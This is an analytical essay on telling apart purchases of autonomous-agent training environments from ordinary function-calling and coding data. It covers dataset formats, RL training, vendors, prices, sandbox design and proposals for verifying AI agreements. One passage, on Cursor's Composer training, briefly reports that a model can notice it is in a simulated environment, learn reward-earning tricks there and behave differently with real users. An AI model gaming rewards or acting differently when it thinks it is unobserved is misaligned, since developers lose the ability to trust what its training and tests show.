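# Telling purchases for autonomous agent training apart from ordinary tool-use data purchases

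## What is being bought, and why anyone would watch it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn first from huge amounts of text and then from smaller sets of material that people make to train them. Developers make some of this material themselves and buy the rest from outside firms: worked examples, automatically marked exercises, and copies of ordinary software in which a model can practise. Here, an order means any purchase or licence of such material from an outside firm. Some proposals for governing AI would permit models that serve as tools but forbid general autonomous agents, which pursue many kinds of goals over many steps with little human direction. One suggested way to catch a developer that breaks such a rule is to look at its orders.

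Two hypothetical orders illustrate the difference. One developer buys 50,000 function-calling examples. Each contains a user's request, a list of software functions the model may use, and the correct function call with its arguments filled in. If the user asks for tomorrow's weather in Lisbon, for example, the model should call the weather function with the city and the date. Another developer buys 300 tasks set in a simulated company with its own mailboxes, shared files and accounts. Each task would take a skilled employee a full day, and the model has to complete it from instruction to result. The first order has more than 160 times as many items, but the second represents about 2,400 hours of skilled work, at eight hours a task.

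Simulated companies of this kind are already on the market. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which relays a report in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer that the technology company Turing created for AI agents to practise office work. The simulation includes financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, workplace disputes and gossip.

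Guessing that the buyer of the simulated company is training an autonomous agent, and that the buyer of the function-calling examples is not, may be right more often than not. But no published study appears to have measured how well the details of an order distinguish the two purposes, so the argument has to rest on what the materials are, how developers train on them, and who else has a use for them.

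### Tools-only rules

A tools-only rule would let a developer build systems that answer questions, draft text or write code on request, but would forbid training for general autonomous work. No government appears to have enacted this proposal. Its wording would determine, among other things, whether a coding assistant that works unattended for an afternoon still counts as a tool.

The case for watching purchases under such a rule is an inference. Models learn long autonomous work partly by practising it, and good practice material is expensive to make, so developers buy some of it. Each purchase involves a seller, a contract and a payment, all of which exist before the finished model does, so an inspector who could see orders might notice forbidden training early.

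The evidence linking practice to ability comes mostly from people in the industry. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and at AI labs large and small, and concluded in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI that making tasks and environments had become a key bottleneck for improving models. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, quotes the analysis firm SemiAnalysis as saying that training environments from the American vendor Surge "played a huge part" in the gains of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Neither source reports an experiment that trains the same model with and without the purchased material, so the size of the effect is a matter of informed opinion.

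### Environment, task, verifier, rollout, trajectory

Firms in this trade do not all use its specialized terms the same way. A spreadsheet example from Barber and Denain is enough to define the main ones.

Suppose a vendor sells a working copy of a spreadsheet program. The copy is an *environment*, the simulated setting in which a model acts, including the actions it can take (clicking a cell, typing a formula, opening a menu) and their effects. A *task* is an instruction to reach a goal in that environment, together with a way to score the result. Here the goal is to turn a raw list of sales into a pivot table, which summarizes revenue by region. The *verifier* scores the result. In this example it is a program that compares the model's table with a reference solution, but for other tasks it may be a suite of software tests or a second language model that scores the work against a written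 rubric. Barber and Denain call the verifier a grader.

One complete attempt at the task is a *rollout*. The model selects the rows of data, inserts a pivot table, puts the regions down the side, sums the revenue column and stops. The verifier then returns a score. The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of what the model observed and did. People also produce trajectories by doing the task while software records the screen and keystrokes.

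The number of environments on an invoice is not a reliable measure of how many tasks were bought. A single spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks. In programming, according to Barber and Denain, an environment more commonly holds just one, such as a code repository frozen at a certain point with a bug and a set of failing tests. An order for 300 coding environments may therefore contain as many tasks as an order for one office environment with 300 tasks.

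### Imitation and practice

Developers train on this material in two main ways. The first, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate worked examples. For the pivot table task, the developer takes one good trajectory and adjusts the model to make the recorded next action more probable at each step.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no worked example. The model attempts the task many times, the verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at the pivot table, and two succeed and score 1 while the other 62 score 0. The average score is about 0.03. In the simplest version of the method, training weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below that average, so each success gets a strong push up (about 0.97) and each failure a slight push down (about 0.03). If all 64 attempts fail,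 every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

The function-calling order suits supervised fine-tuning, since every example includes its correct answer, while the simulated-company order suits RL because it comes with verifiers. But each can also serve the other purpose. A developer can score a model's function calls against the stored answers for RL, or can let a model practise in the simulated company, keep the successful trajectories, and train another model to imitate them. It can also use the same tasks purely as a test. RL is the most common reason to buy environments. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps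 10 or 20 to 1. But vendors often don't know how customers use the environments after delivery. When Barber and Denain asked how far customers used them for RL and how far to generate example trajectories, one founder replied that this "would be pretty hard to answer".

### The vendors

Until recently, a buyer's choice of seller was enough to guess what an order contained. Specialist startups built environments, while labelling firms recruited people to write and grade examples. Now the older labelling and recruitment firms, among them Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, also sell environments. Their advantage, one founder told Barber and Denain, is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire. Specialists are still raising money too. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 from venture funds and from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and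 Meta, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*.

Mercor's purchase of Deeptune in July 2026 shows how the two trades fit together. Deeptune, a New York startup, copies office software so that a model can practise by trial and error on a simulated spreadsheet or a queue of customer records. Riley (2026) explains the division of labour in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*: Mercor's network of more than five million experts writes the tasks and the verifiers, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the tasks run. Mercor was already a Deeptune customer. After a merger like this, a payment to a labelling firm could be for either of the two orders above, so a monitor would need the description of the goods as well as the name on the invoice.

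CNA (2026) reported in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, about twice its value a year earlier. Individual orders are far smaller. The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. One put the price of a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack at around $300,000. At those prices, the 300 tasks in the simulated-company order would cost $60,000 to $600,000, and the software might cost a few hundred thousand more. Day-long tasks probably cost close to $2,000 each or more, and at the rare price of $20,000, the 300 tasks would cost $6 million.

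Labs also build some environments in-house, which avoids a vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had been doing "substantially more" of this. Software companies such as Salesforce are natural partners for environments based on their own products. Labs are forming more partnerships with such companies, though the terms are mostly unknown to outsiders.

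### What verification proposals monitor

Researchers have worked out in some detail how states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, and the main proposals begin with chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how inspectors could locate the world's AI chips, confirm that known chips are not running a large training run, and check that a safety evaluation tested the right model. The tools include chip registries, visits to data centres, security cameras and satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions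 on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for policing a ban on certain research, including automated review of a lab's code, resident auditors, search warrants and sting operations.

The spending discussed in this literature is on hardware and people. Scher and Thiergart suggest using financial intelligence to track purchases of chips, other data-centre components and the raw materials for them. Scher would use it to detect chip rentals and hiring. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calls financial and procurement intelligence very well suited to finding covert training, and estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a large Meta model, would cost roughly $441 million. The draft treaty that Scher takes as his starting point, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*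 (2025), would track smuggled chips on the black market. Baker and colleagues include a general financial audit, which checks whether an organisation's cash flows add up, but rank it among the weaker supplements. Such an audit might reveal payments to a data vendor if someone looked for them.

None of Scher's 28 mechanisms consists of monitoring purchases of data or environments. His list does include inspectors reviewing what goes into a training run, and he mentions a possible limit of 5 percent on the share of computer code in the training data. He also mentions high-quality RL environments as something governments might want to keep from spreading to other developers. Reviewing training data requires proof that a given dataset really trained a given model, and Scher judges that the methods for this need more research. A record of purchases would not provide that proof either, but an inspector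 could use it to decide what data to ask about.

Hardware gets the emphasis for good reasons. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are physical objects, so they are easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms. Baker and colleagues compare the inputs to AI on two scales, how narrowly each one serves large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Chips rank high on both. Training data is only somewhat specialised, because smaller and unrelated projects use similar datasets, and it takes up little space.

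Small footprint is a weaker objection for purchased environments than for data in general, because making an environment can take many people even if the finished product fits on a portable drive. Dagher reports that Mercor engaged 256 professionals, with nearly 13 years' experience on average, to build simulated firms for one recent evaluation suite, and that each spent five to ten days on the work. Any of them could describe that work, though perhaps not the buyer's plans. The lack of specialisation is a more serious objection, since makers of permitted tools may buy the same goods.

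Measuring computing power would also not be enough to verify a tools-only rule, because two training runs could use the same chips for the same number of hours, one to make a better function-caller and the other to make an agent that runs a department. Baker and colleagues note that rough measurements such as power draw may distinguish a model's development from its everyday use, but are too coarse to check a rule against specific types of development. A tools-only rule is a rule of that kind, so inspectors would need evidence about the content of the training. Orders are one source of that evidence, because they describe some of the content in writing.

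Dagher's proposal is the closest existing one, but it aims to stop American vendors from supplying Chinese labs. The six largest of these labs reportedly spend more than $500 million a year with American data companies, though ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* cautions that environments account for only part of such sales. According to Dagher, "virtually no laws" govern this trade. He would ban sales to listed Chinese developers and require vendors to find out, before selling to anyone else, who owns the buyer and what the data will train. He thinks this is enforceable because data vendors serve a handful of well-known customers. That may be enough for export control, which depends mostly on establishing who the buyer is. Under a tools-only rule, the same well-known customer could place both lawful and unlawful orders, and the vendor would have to rely on the customer's word to tell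 them apart.

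## What function-calling and coding-assistant data contain

An order for function-calling data arrives as a file of short records. In the format that Liu, Hoang and colleagues set out in *APIGen* (2024), the Lisbon request from the hypothetical order might look like this:

```
{
  "query": "What will the weather be in Lisbon on 12 March 2026?",
  "tools": [
    {"name": "get_forecast",
     "description": "Returns the forecast for a city on a date.",
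     "parameters": {
       "city":  {"type": "string", "required": true},
       "date":  {"type": "string", "required": true},
       "units": {"type": "string", "required": false}}},
    {"name": "get_exchange_rate",
     "description": "Converts one currency into another.",
     "parameters": {
       "from": {"type": "string", "required": true},
       "to":   {"type": "string", "required": true}}}
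  ],
  "answers": [
    {"name": "get_forecast",
     "arguments": {"city": "Lisbon", "date": "2026-03-12"}}
  ]
}
```

Each function has a name, a description and a list of parameters, which a call fills in with values. Each parameter has a type, such as text (a "string") or a whole number, and is marked as required or optional. To get this record right, the model has to choose the forecast function over the currency function, copy the city and rewrite the date in the expected form. It can leave out the units because the user didn't ask for any.

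The record ends with the call, so it doesn't include the forecast the weather service would send back or the reply the model would then write to the user. A developer can therefore train a model to imitate 50,000 of these records without running any functions.

There are two common ways to check a model's answer. One is to match its structure. A program parses the call into a syntax tree, which maps its parts, and checks that the function name is right and that each required argument is present and has the right type. Named arguments can come in any order, so a call can give the date before the city and still pass. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a 2025 paper on a widely used public test of this skill, presents the method as scaling easily to thousands of functions. The other way is to run the call and look at the result, which catches mistakes that matching can miss,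 such as a correctly formatted date that the weather service rejects. Looking up a forecast changes nothing, so a checker can run the call repeatedly without a private copy of the weather service.

### Records written by models

People write very little of the public data. Liu and colleagues at the software company Salesforce started with 16,464 web services from an earlier collection, kept the 3,539 that still worked and had usable documentation, and added 134 Python functions. For each batch of records, their program randomly picked some functions and a few example records, and a language model wrote new requests with the matching calls. Other software then checked the format and ran each call, and another language model judged whether the result answered the request.

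Liu and colleagues aimed for 40,000 records from each of four models, but only 33,659 from the best model and 13,769 from the worst passed the checks. They released about 60,000 records from the two best models, and three people who inspected 600 of these found minor problems in 28. Models scored lower on the Berkeley test when rejected records were added back to their training data. A model trained on the checked data ranked sixth on that test, ahead of several versions of GPT-4, though it had only about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

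They also made 8,000 records in which the right answer is to make no call, by removing the function that the request needed or one of its required parameters. These records were meant to teach the model to decline instead of inventing a call.

Each record in the APIGen set, which is now more than two years old, covers one request and one response. Later sets add conversation, tool results and changes that persist.

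### From one call to a recorded session

The APIGen set already includes the simplest extension. If a user asks for the weather in both Palo Alto and Paris, the correct answer is two calls to the same function, made at once. Neither call depends on the other, so the record needs no new field.

When one function call depends on another, the record must include what the first call returned. Suppose a shop's customer asks when her parcel will arrive. The model must look up her order number and then use it to look up the delivery date. Neither lookup changes the shop's database, and everything the model needs to continue is in the text of the conversation, so a vendor could produce this record from a fixed table of made-up orders.

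Stored state becomes necessary when a call changes something that a later step or the final check depends on. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Salesforce's successor to APIGen, needs stored state. It uses the simulated shop and airline from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. The τ-bench functions include 15 that only read the database and 13 that write to it. A call that cancels an order is a write. If the customer later asks to return the same order, the software must have stored the cancellation in order to reject the return.

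The method begins with a plan for each task. A program selects a sequence of functions in which the output of one can serve as input to another, and a language model writes a customer's request, the correct sequence of calls and the expected replies. The program then runs the calls in the simulated shop or airline and logs every change to the database. Short tests check the calls against company policy, and a panel of language models votes on whether the changes fulfil the request. A plan that fails is sent back with comments for another attempt. With comments, 70 percent of the plans eventually pass, compared with 28 percent without them.

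Next, one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent. The customer model reveals details gradually and has no information about the functions. Prabhakar and colleagues keep a conversation only if the database ends in the planned state and the agent gave the expected replies. The public set has 5,000 of these conversations, averaging 7 tool calls and 6 customer turns.

Only the vendor of such a set has to run the simulated shop. Prabhakar and colleagues trained their own models by imitation on the text of the finished conversations. An order for 5,000 such conversations can therefore consist of text alone, even though a working simulation produced every one. A monitor considering stored state needs to know whether the delivery includes the simulation itself.

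Their largest model, with 70 billion parameters, completed 56.2 percent of the τ-bench tasks, compared with 38.2 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, a general model of the same size from Meta. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the new data, because training and testing used the same shop and airline, and the training mix also contained APIGen records and other agent data.

### What the Berkeley test now covers

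The best-known test of function calling, run by the Gorilla project at the University of California, Berkeley, has moved in the same direction. The project's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* lists four versions. The first covered single and parallel calls, and the second added functions contributed by companies and open-source programmers. The third, released in September 2024, added multi-turn conversations, multi-step tasks and a new scoring system based on the state of the simulated services. The fourth, which is the current version, adds web search, managing a memory that the model can read and write, and sensitivity to format changes. *BFCL-v4*, from the documentation of a separate testing tool called EvalScope, describes these skills as building blocks for agents.

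Models still have room to improve on this version. LLM Reference, a site that tracks test results, lists a best overall score of 77.5 percent and dates the official table to 12 April 2026. So a company that only wants its model to call functions well and rank well for it now has an ordinary commercial reason to train on searches, memory and long conversations. A few years ago, it would have bought data more like the Lisbon record.

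### A million and a half recordings

*TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,527,259 trajectories. Its tools come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Xu and colleagues found about 2,800 such servers, discarded those that needed a login or couldn't be reached in the required way, tested the rest, and kept 495, which together offer more than 2,000 tools.

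Five language models wrote tasks for these tools, and most of the tasks needed one to three tools. One of the five also rated the tasks for difficulty, realism and ease of checking. Three models then attempted the tasks on the live servers, and software recorded their reasoning, tool calls and the results. Rule-based filters removed attempts with failed calls, and one of the three models judged whether each attempt, including its own, had finished the job without wasted steps. The researchers also added requests that the available tools could not satisfy, variants of the tasks set in other people's circumstances, and conversations with follow-up questions.

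Even this very large set probably contains little stored state. A server that anyone can use without logging in is unlikely to hold a private mailbox or bank account for the model to change, so much of the set is probably lookups.

Xu and colleagues compare their set with four earlier ones. The table adds the original APIGen set.

| Public set | Records | With several user turns | Where the tool results come from |
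|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen | about 60,000 | none | the records contain none |
| APIGen-MT | 5,000 | 5,000 | functions run in a simulated shop or airline |
| ToolACE | 11,300 | 509 | a language model imitating the tools |
| Hermes Function-Calling V1 | 11,570 | 1,890 | functions actually run |
| Nemotron (tool-use part) | 310,051 | 199,610 | not disclosed |
| Toucan | 1,527,259 | 567,262 | live public servers |

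After a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to imitate the recordings in Toucan, its overall score on the third version of the Berkeley test rose from 61.7 to 70.5 percent, just ahead of GPT-4.5 Preview. Its score on multi-turn tasks rose from 26 to 47 percent. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved overall, but its score on one measure of single calls fell from 84 to 79 percent. A developer who wants a model to handle both multi-turn tasks and single calls well therefore has reason to use both kinds of data.

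Anyone can download the APIGen set under a licence that allows commercial use, and Xu and colleagues also published theirs openly. A developer who pays for function-calling data in 2026 presumably wants something the free sets lack, such as records for its own private functions, a particular industry's rules, or conversations in which calls change a database. If so, the simplest records will be rarer in the lawful orders a monitor sees than in lawful training, because buyers will get those records free and pay for more complicated ones. This is an inference from the supply of free data, since vendors don't publish what they sell.

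### Completions, edits, preferences and repairs

The data behind coding assistants has a similar range, from records that need no software at all to whole working computers.

The fields of a completion record are the code before a gap, the code after it and the missing text. A developer can make millions of these records by cutting gaps in existing programs. The records train a model only to fill the gap. Code editors use this skill to suggest text in grey as a programmer types.

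An edit record contains an instruction, such as making a function accept dates in two formats, and a file before and after the change. The model learns to produce the new file or only the changed lines. It takes no intermediate actions, so it can learn the task by imitation alone.

A preference pair contains one request, two answers and a label for the better answer. Both answers may run correctly, but a programmer may prefer the shorter or more readable one. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. Labels can also come from users' behaviour. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from live use and turns users' reactions into rewards, according to daily.dev's summary of a Cursor post. One sign of a good edit is that it stays in the user's code. Cursor can release a new version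 of the model every five hours through this training. A company with enough users can use this method to replace some of the preference data it would otherwise buy.

A repository repair contains much more data. It includes a snapshot of an entire software project, a bug report or feature request, tests that pass once the problem is solved, and usually a reference solution. A model can learn by imitating the reference solution, in which case the record is just a very large edit. To practise the repair, the model has to open files, change some, run the program, read the error and try again, and every change must still be there at the next step. Coding data used for this kind of practice therefore needs stored state, as the simulated shop does.

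### How Cursor trains its coding assistant

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), early systems completed code, later ones answered requests as chat assistants, and in the past year programmers widely adopted agents that navigate a project on their own. Cursor's own products have gone through all of these stages. The company still uses a small, fast model called Tab for completions, and its agent, Composer, is a much larger model.

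Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a freely available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It first trained the model further on a large body of text that was mostly code, then briefly on worked examples of coding tasks. Up to this point, a monitor would have seen only text. Cursor then trained the model with RL on a large set of coding tasks, in environments made to imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible.

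One rollout in this stage is a whole working session. The model receives one request, then reads and edits files, runs commands, and searches the project and the web until it stops. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied part of the infrastructure, says a session takes perhaps 50 turns. The model's reward depends mainly on whether the code is correct, concise, and consistent with good practice, with smaller rewards and penalties for things such as style and leaving a to-do list unfinished.

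Each session runs in its own virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. These machines can run everything a programmer uses, including a web browser and a graphical desktop. Cursor manages hundreds of thousands of them in a single cluster, can start more than 500 a second, and can save and copy a machine mid-session. It also runs a duplicate of its own servers so that tools such as code search work in training as they do for customers.

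Cursor said all this served a narrow purpose, though an inspector could take it for preparation to build a general office worker. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia that the company cared only about "software engineering inside Cursor and inside Cursor only". He explained that the machines have to look real because a model can sometimes detect that it is in an imitation. It may then learn tricks that earn reward there and behave differently with customers. This kind of realism affects the quality of training, and a company with a single narrow product needs it as much as any other.

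The training seems to have worked. On Cursor's own test, built from its engineers' real sessions, the score rose from 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 percent for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7 percent. On a public set of bug repairs, Composer 2 scored about the same as Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5. The gains come from both the extra code training and the RL, but Cursor reports that scores climbed steadily during RL, so RL accounts for some of them. This is better evidence than the vendors' customers have offered for purchased environments, although Cursor was assessing its own product.

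Little of this would necessarily have appeared in an order. The virtual machines run on the same internal platform as Cursor's cloud agents, which customers can start from a phone, the web or the messaging app Slack, according to AI Engineer. Cursor also generates many of its tasks automatically. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the next version used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working project, and the model being trained has to rebuild it, which is checked with the project's existing tests. Cursor might also have bought data, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an outside account of Composer 2.5, lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

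A competitor with the same goal but no cloud product would have to build such machines from scratch or buy them. Orders for full virtual computers may therefore come disproportionately from smaller makers of coding assistants, while the largest agent developers do not appear in a vendor's sales records. The number of tasks is also a poor guide. Cursor never trains on the same task twice in a run, so even a single-purpose coding model can need a very large number of them.

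### Which fields still mark an ordinary order

Some orders remain easy to classify. If every record contains a request, a list of functions and a stored call, with no tool results, the buyer is training a model to make a single decision. The same is true of code completions and edits to one file. These records don't give a model practice at continuing after its first action. But a developer of autonomous agents may buy them too, because agents also need to fill in arguments correctly.

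Tool results and several turns of conversation used to be a reasonable sign of agent training. Both now appear in free datasets and in the standard test of function calling, so on their own they are very weak evidence of the buyer's purpose.

The ratio of the model's actions to people's messages is more useful. In the Salesforce conversations, the model makes roughly one tool call for each turn by the customer, who keeps steering the work. In a Composer session, one request may lead to 50 turns by the model. A monitor could calculate this ratio from a sample of records without knowing anything about the buyer. It would distinguish a customer-service assistant from an agent that works alone. It would also classify Composer as an agent, since programmers now hand over a job and come back later.

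Short, vague instructions don't help to tell the two apart either. Real programmers write that way, so a brief instruction doesn't mean that the model has to work out its own goals. The median instruction in Cursor's test is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests with which Cursor compares it. The median solution still changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public sets of bug repairs.

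For orders that include working computers, the distinction between an assistant and an agent has largely disappeared, and the main remaining difference is the content of the tasks. Code projects, test programs and developer tools suggest a programming product, while mailboxes, invoices and personnel files suggest something broader. The same machine can run either, so an inspector would need the list of installed software and a sample of the instructions to tell which one a buyer had ordered.

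Even the content of the data is evidence only of what the buyer wanted at the time. In June 2026, a few months after the Composer 2 report, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor was training its first model from scratch and intended it for more than coding. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, and Cursor (2026) described its path as going from completing the next few lines of code to building "AI teammates". The virtual machines Cursor built for a coding assistant already had a browser and a desktop.

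## Stateful sandboxes

A stateful sandbox is an isolated copy of a computer or application that keeps the effects of each action and can return to its starting state. Cursor trains its coding model in virtual machines of this kind. The sandboxes that developers buy range from a snapshot of one code project to a simulated company.

### From saved state to reset

Suppose a developer wants a model to handle requests in a ticket tracker, a program where a company's staff record bugs and chores. A vendor delivers a working imitation of the tracker with a saved starting state, which consists of 40 tickets, user accounts and settings.

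*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis published by SemiAnalysis, describes a two-layer design for this kind of product, using tools from the company HUD as an example. Both layers sit in a container, which packages a program with whatever it needs to run and isolates it from the rest of the machine. The lower layer is the application. The upper layer is a tool server, which uses the Model Context Protocol to give the model a list of permitted actions, such as typing text or clicking a point on the screen. The server turns each action into an operation in the application and sends back the result.

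One rollout in the ticket tracker would go like this:

1. The training software starts a fresh container and loads the 40 tickets.
2. The model reads its instruction, which is to report a broken login page and assign the job to Priya. It asks the tool server to create a ticket.
3. The server creates the ticket, so the tracker now holds 41.
4. The server returns an observation, such as the new ticket's number or a picture of the changed screen.
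5. The model uses that number to assign the ticket to Priya, then stops.
6. A verifier scores the attempt, and the software restores the 40 tickets or discards the container.

Without the last step, the next attempt would begin with the login ticket already in place, and the model might get credit for work it had done earlier. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a training setup of this kind for Jira, a real ticket tracker, and Confluence, a program for shared company documents. A ticket that the model creates appears when it later lists the tickets, and the software restores the original data each time it computes a reward.

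The starting state also determines which tasks are possible. In the imitation mail program in *CUA-Gym* (2026), a developer can load different messages, labels and unread counts without changing the program's code, and each new mailbox allows new tasks. Live websites don't permit this. They require logins, limit how often a visitor can return, and can't be reset to an earlier state. Div Garg, whose startup AGI sells imitation websites, says developers also want to run thousands of agents at once, and "if you do that on a real website, you will get blocked" (*Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents*, The Star, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times).

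RL scores many attempts at the same task, so it needs separate copies of the sandbox to keep the attempts from interfering with each other. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) ran 16 attempts at each task, each in its own container. Large developers run far more sandboxes. According to Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, a single job at the Chinese company DeepSeek can request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and one cluster of about 160 machines has run some 380,000 at once. Sandboxes can share machines this densely because they spend most of their time waiting for the model's next action. About 90 percent of them used no more than 5 percent of the processing power they had requested.

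An order would not show any of these copies. A buyer that receives one container can run it once or a million times, so a monitor can learn from the paperwork what a model could train on, but not how much it trained.

### Four grades of environment

Environments differ in how much of a workplace they reproduce. The last column of this table is inferred from published environments, not actual orders.

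| Grade | What the model can change | What an order would specify |
|---|---|---|
| No environment | Nothing | Number of records, their fields, reference answers |
| Code container | Files in one software project | The project and its version, operating system, installed packages, tests, network access |
| Clone of one application | Records in one imitation website or program | The product to copy, the functions that must work, starting data, a way to reset it |
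| Linked applications | Records in several programs that share people and data | The list of programs, accounts and permissions, shared history, messages that arrive mid-task, anything kept between sessions |

A specification for a code container can be very short. Huang and colleagues give a sample request for a sandbox with one stored project, four processor cores and four gigabytes of memory. The sandbox shuts down after five idle minutes and can download from the main Python package library but not the JavaScript one. The project itself is the expensive part. ChinaTalk reports that vendors spend heavily on companies' private code because it comes with real bugs and the engineers' fixes. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired some defunct startups just to get more of this code.

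Clones of applications can be close enough to the original to cause legal trouble. In the summer of 2025, United Airlines sent Garg's company, AGI, a takedown notice over a replica of its website that copied its booking menus and logo. Garg removed the logo and renamed the site "Fly Unified". AGI has also made clones called Omnizon, Staynb and Go Mail.

Linked applications reproduce how work moves between programs. Kourabi and Patel describe an environment with Slack, a browser and a code editor, where a colleague can message the model halfway through a job to ask for a different feature. According to Dina, Bespoke Labs builds simulated firms that contain codebases, system logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads.

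Some products fall between two grades. Mehta and colleagues describe an environment, sold by their employer Surge, that simulates the support desk of a fictional computer-parts shop. It comes as a single container holding the tasks and their scoring rubrics, a tool server, the company's data, instructions for the agent, and definitions of 23 tools. The data covers more than 2,500 items of 14 types, including orders, warranties, promotions and company policies, and one customer question may involve several of them. But the model reaches all of it through one server and has no separate chat program or browser, so a seller could honestly describe the product as either one application or a simulated company.

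### Prices and quantities

Kourabi and Patel report that website clones often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for users. At that price, every hundred sites would cost $2 million. OpenAI would pay only once, because later models can train on the same sites.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack, which is 15 times as much. Part of the difference is probably that a chat program has more parts that have to work together. Most visitors to a booking site search, choose and pay. In a chat program, a message has to appear in the right channel, notify the right people, turn up in later searches and stay hidden from anyone without permission.

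Both figures come from people in or close to the trade, not from published contracts. Price is also an uncertain guide to fidelity. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. If a simple website sells for $20,000 non-exclusively, a buyer that wanted to keep it from competitors might pay $80,000 to $100,000.

Comparable prices for linked applications don't seem to be public. Building a chat program, a code host and an email system from scratch to the standard of the $300,000 copy could cost close to a million dollars, but a vendor that already has the parts can reuse them.

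Estimates of the total volume are also rough. ForkLog, a technology news site, credits Turing with more than 1,000 simulations of services such as Salesforce, LinkedIn and Gmail. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies in the business and think Anthropic works with over a dozen of them. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Inc. Russia reports that Halluminate, a vendor of simulated financial work with nine employees, says it earns at a rate of more than $50 million a year. Halluminate also says that four of the five large American labs with closed models are paying customers, according to the same report.

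The products are also changing. At the end of 2025, The Star described Plato as one of the startups that copied popular websites, though its founder, Robert Farlow, already wanted environments that "capture entire jobs that people do". By October 2026, the company had raised money to build simulated jobs, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Stored state as evidence of purpose

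Stored state alone is weak evidence that a purchase is for autonomous agent training. The Jira environment and the simulated shop behind APIGen-MT both need it for ordinary function calls. In Jira, for example, a model can't practise adding a sub-task to a new ticket unless the software has saved the ticket.

DeepSeek's platform has a separate stateless service for short jobs such as compiling a program or marking a competition-style coding answer. The platform uses containers for both software engineering and general tool use, so an order for containers would not distinguish a coding assistant from a function-caller or an office agent.

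Buyers training models for narrow tasks also want application clones. Kourabi and Patel describe small firms that train custom models for large companies, typically to work in Salesforce or to open and close Jira tickets. A tools-only rule might well permit both uses. An order for clones also might not be for training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one sandbox service that handles RL, evaluations and synthetic data production through the same interface.

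Mehta and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a rich environment can serve a modest purpose. They trained the Chinese model GLM-4.6 on 1,000 tasks in the simulated support desk, then tested it on public benchmarks it had not trained on.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks at the same support desk | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Berkeley test, single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
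| Berkeley test, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench, customer service in a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

A company that only wanted better function calls would have some reason to buy this environment, but it would also get a model that was better at long tasks in software it was not trained on, such as managing servers or marking students' assignments. The purchase could therefore serve a lawful purpose and still produce an ability that the rule was meant to prevent. Surge has a stake in the result. The researchers also did not compare the support desk with a simpler environment, so part of the improvement might have been possible with much cheaper material.

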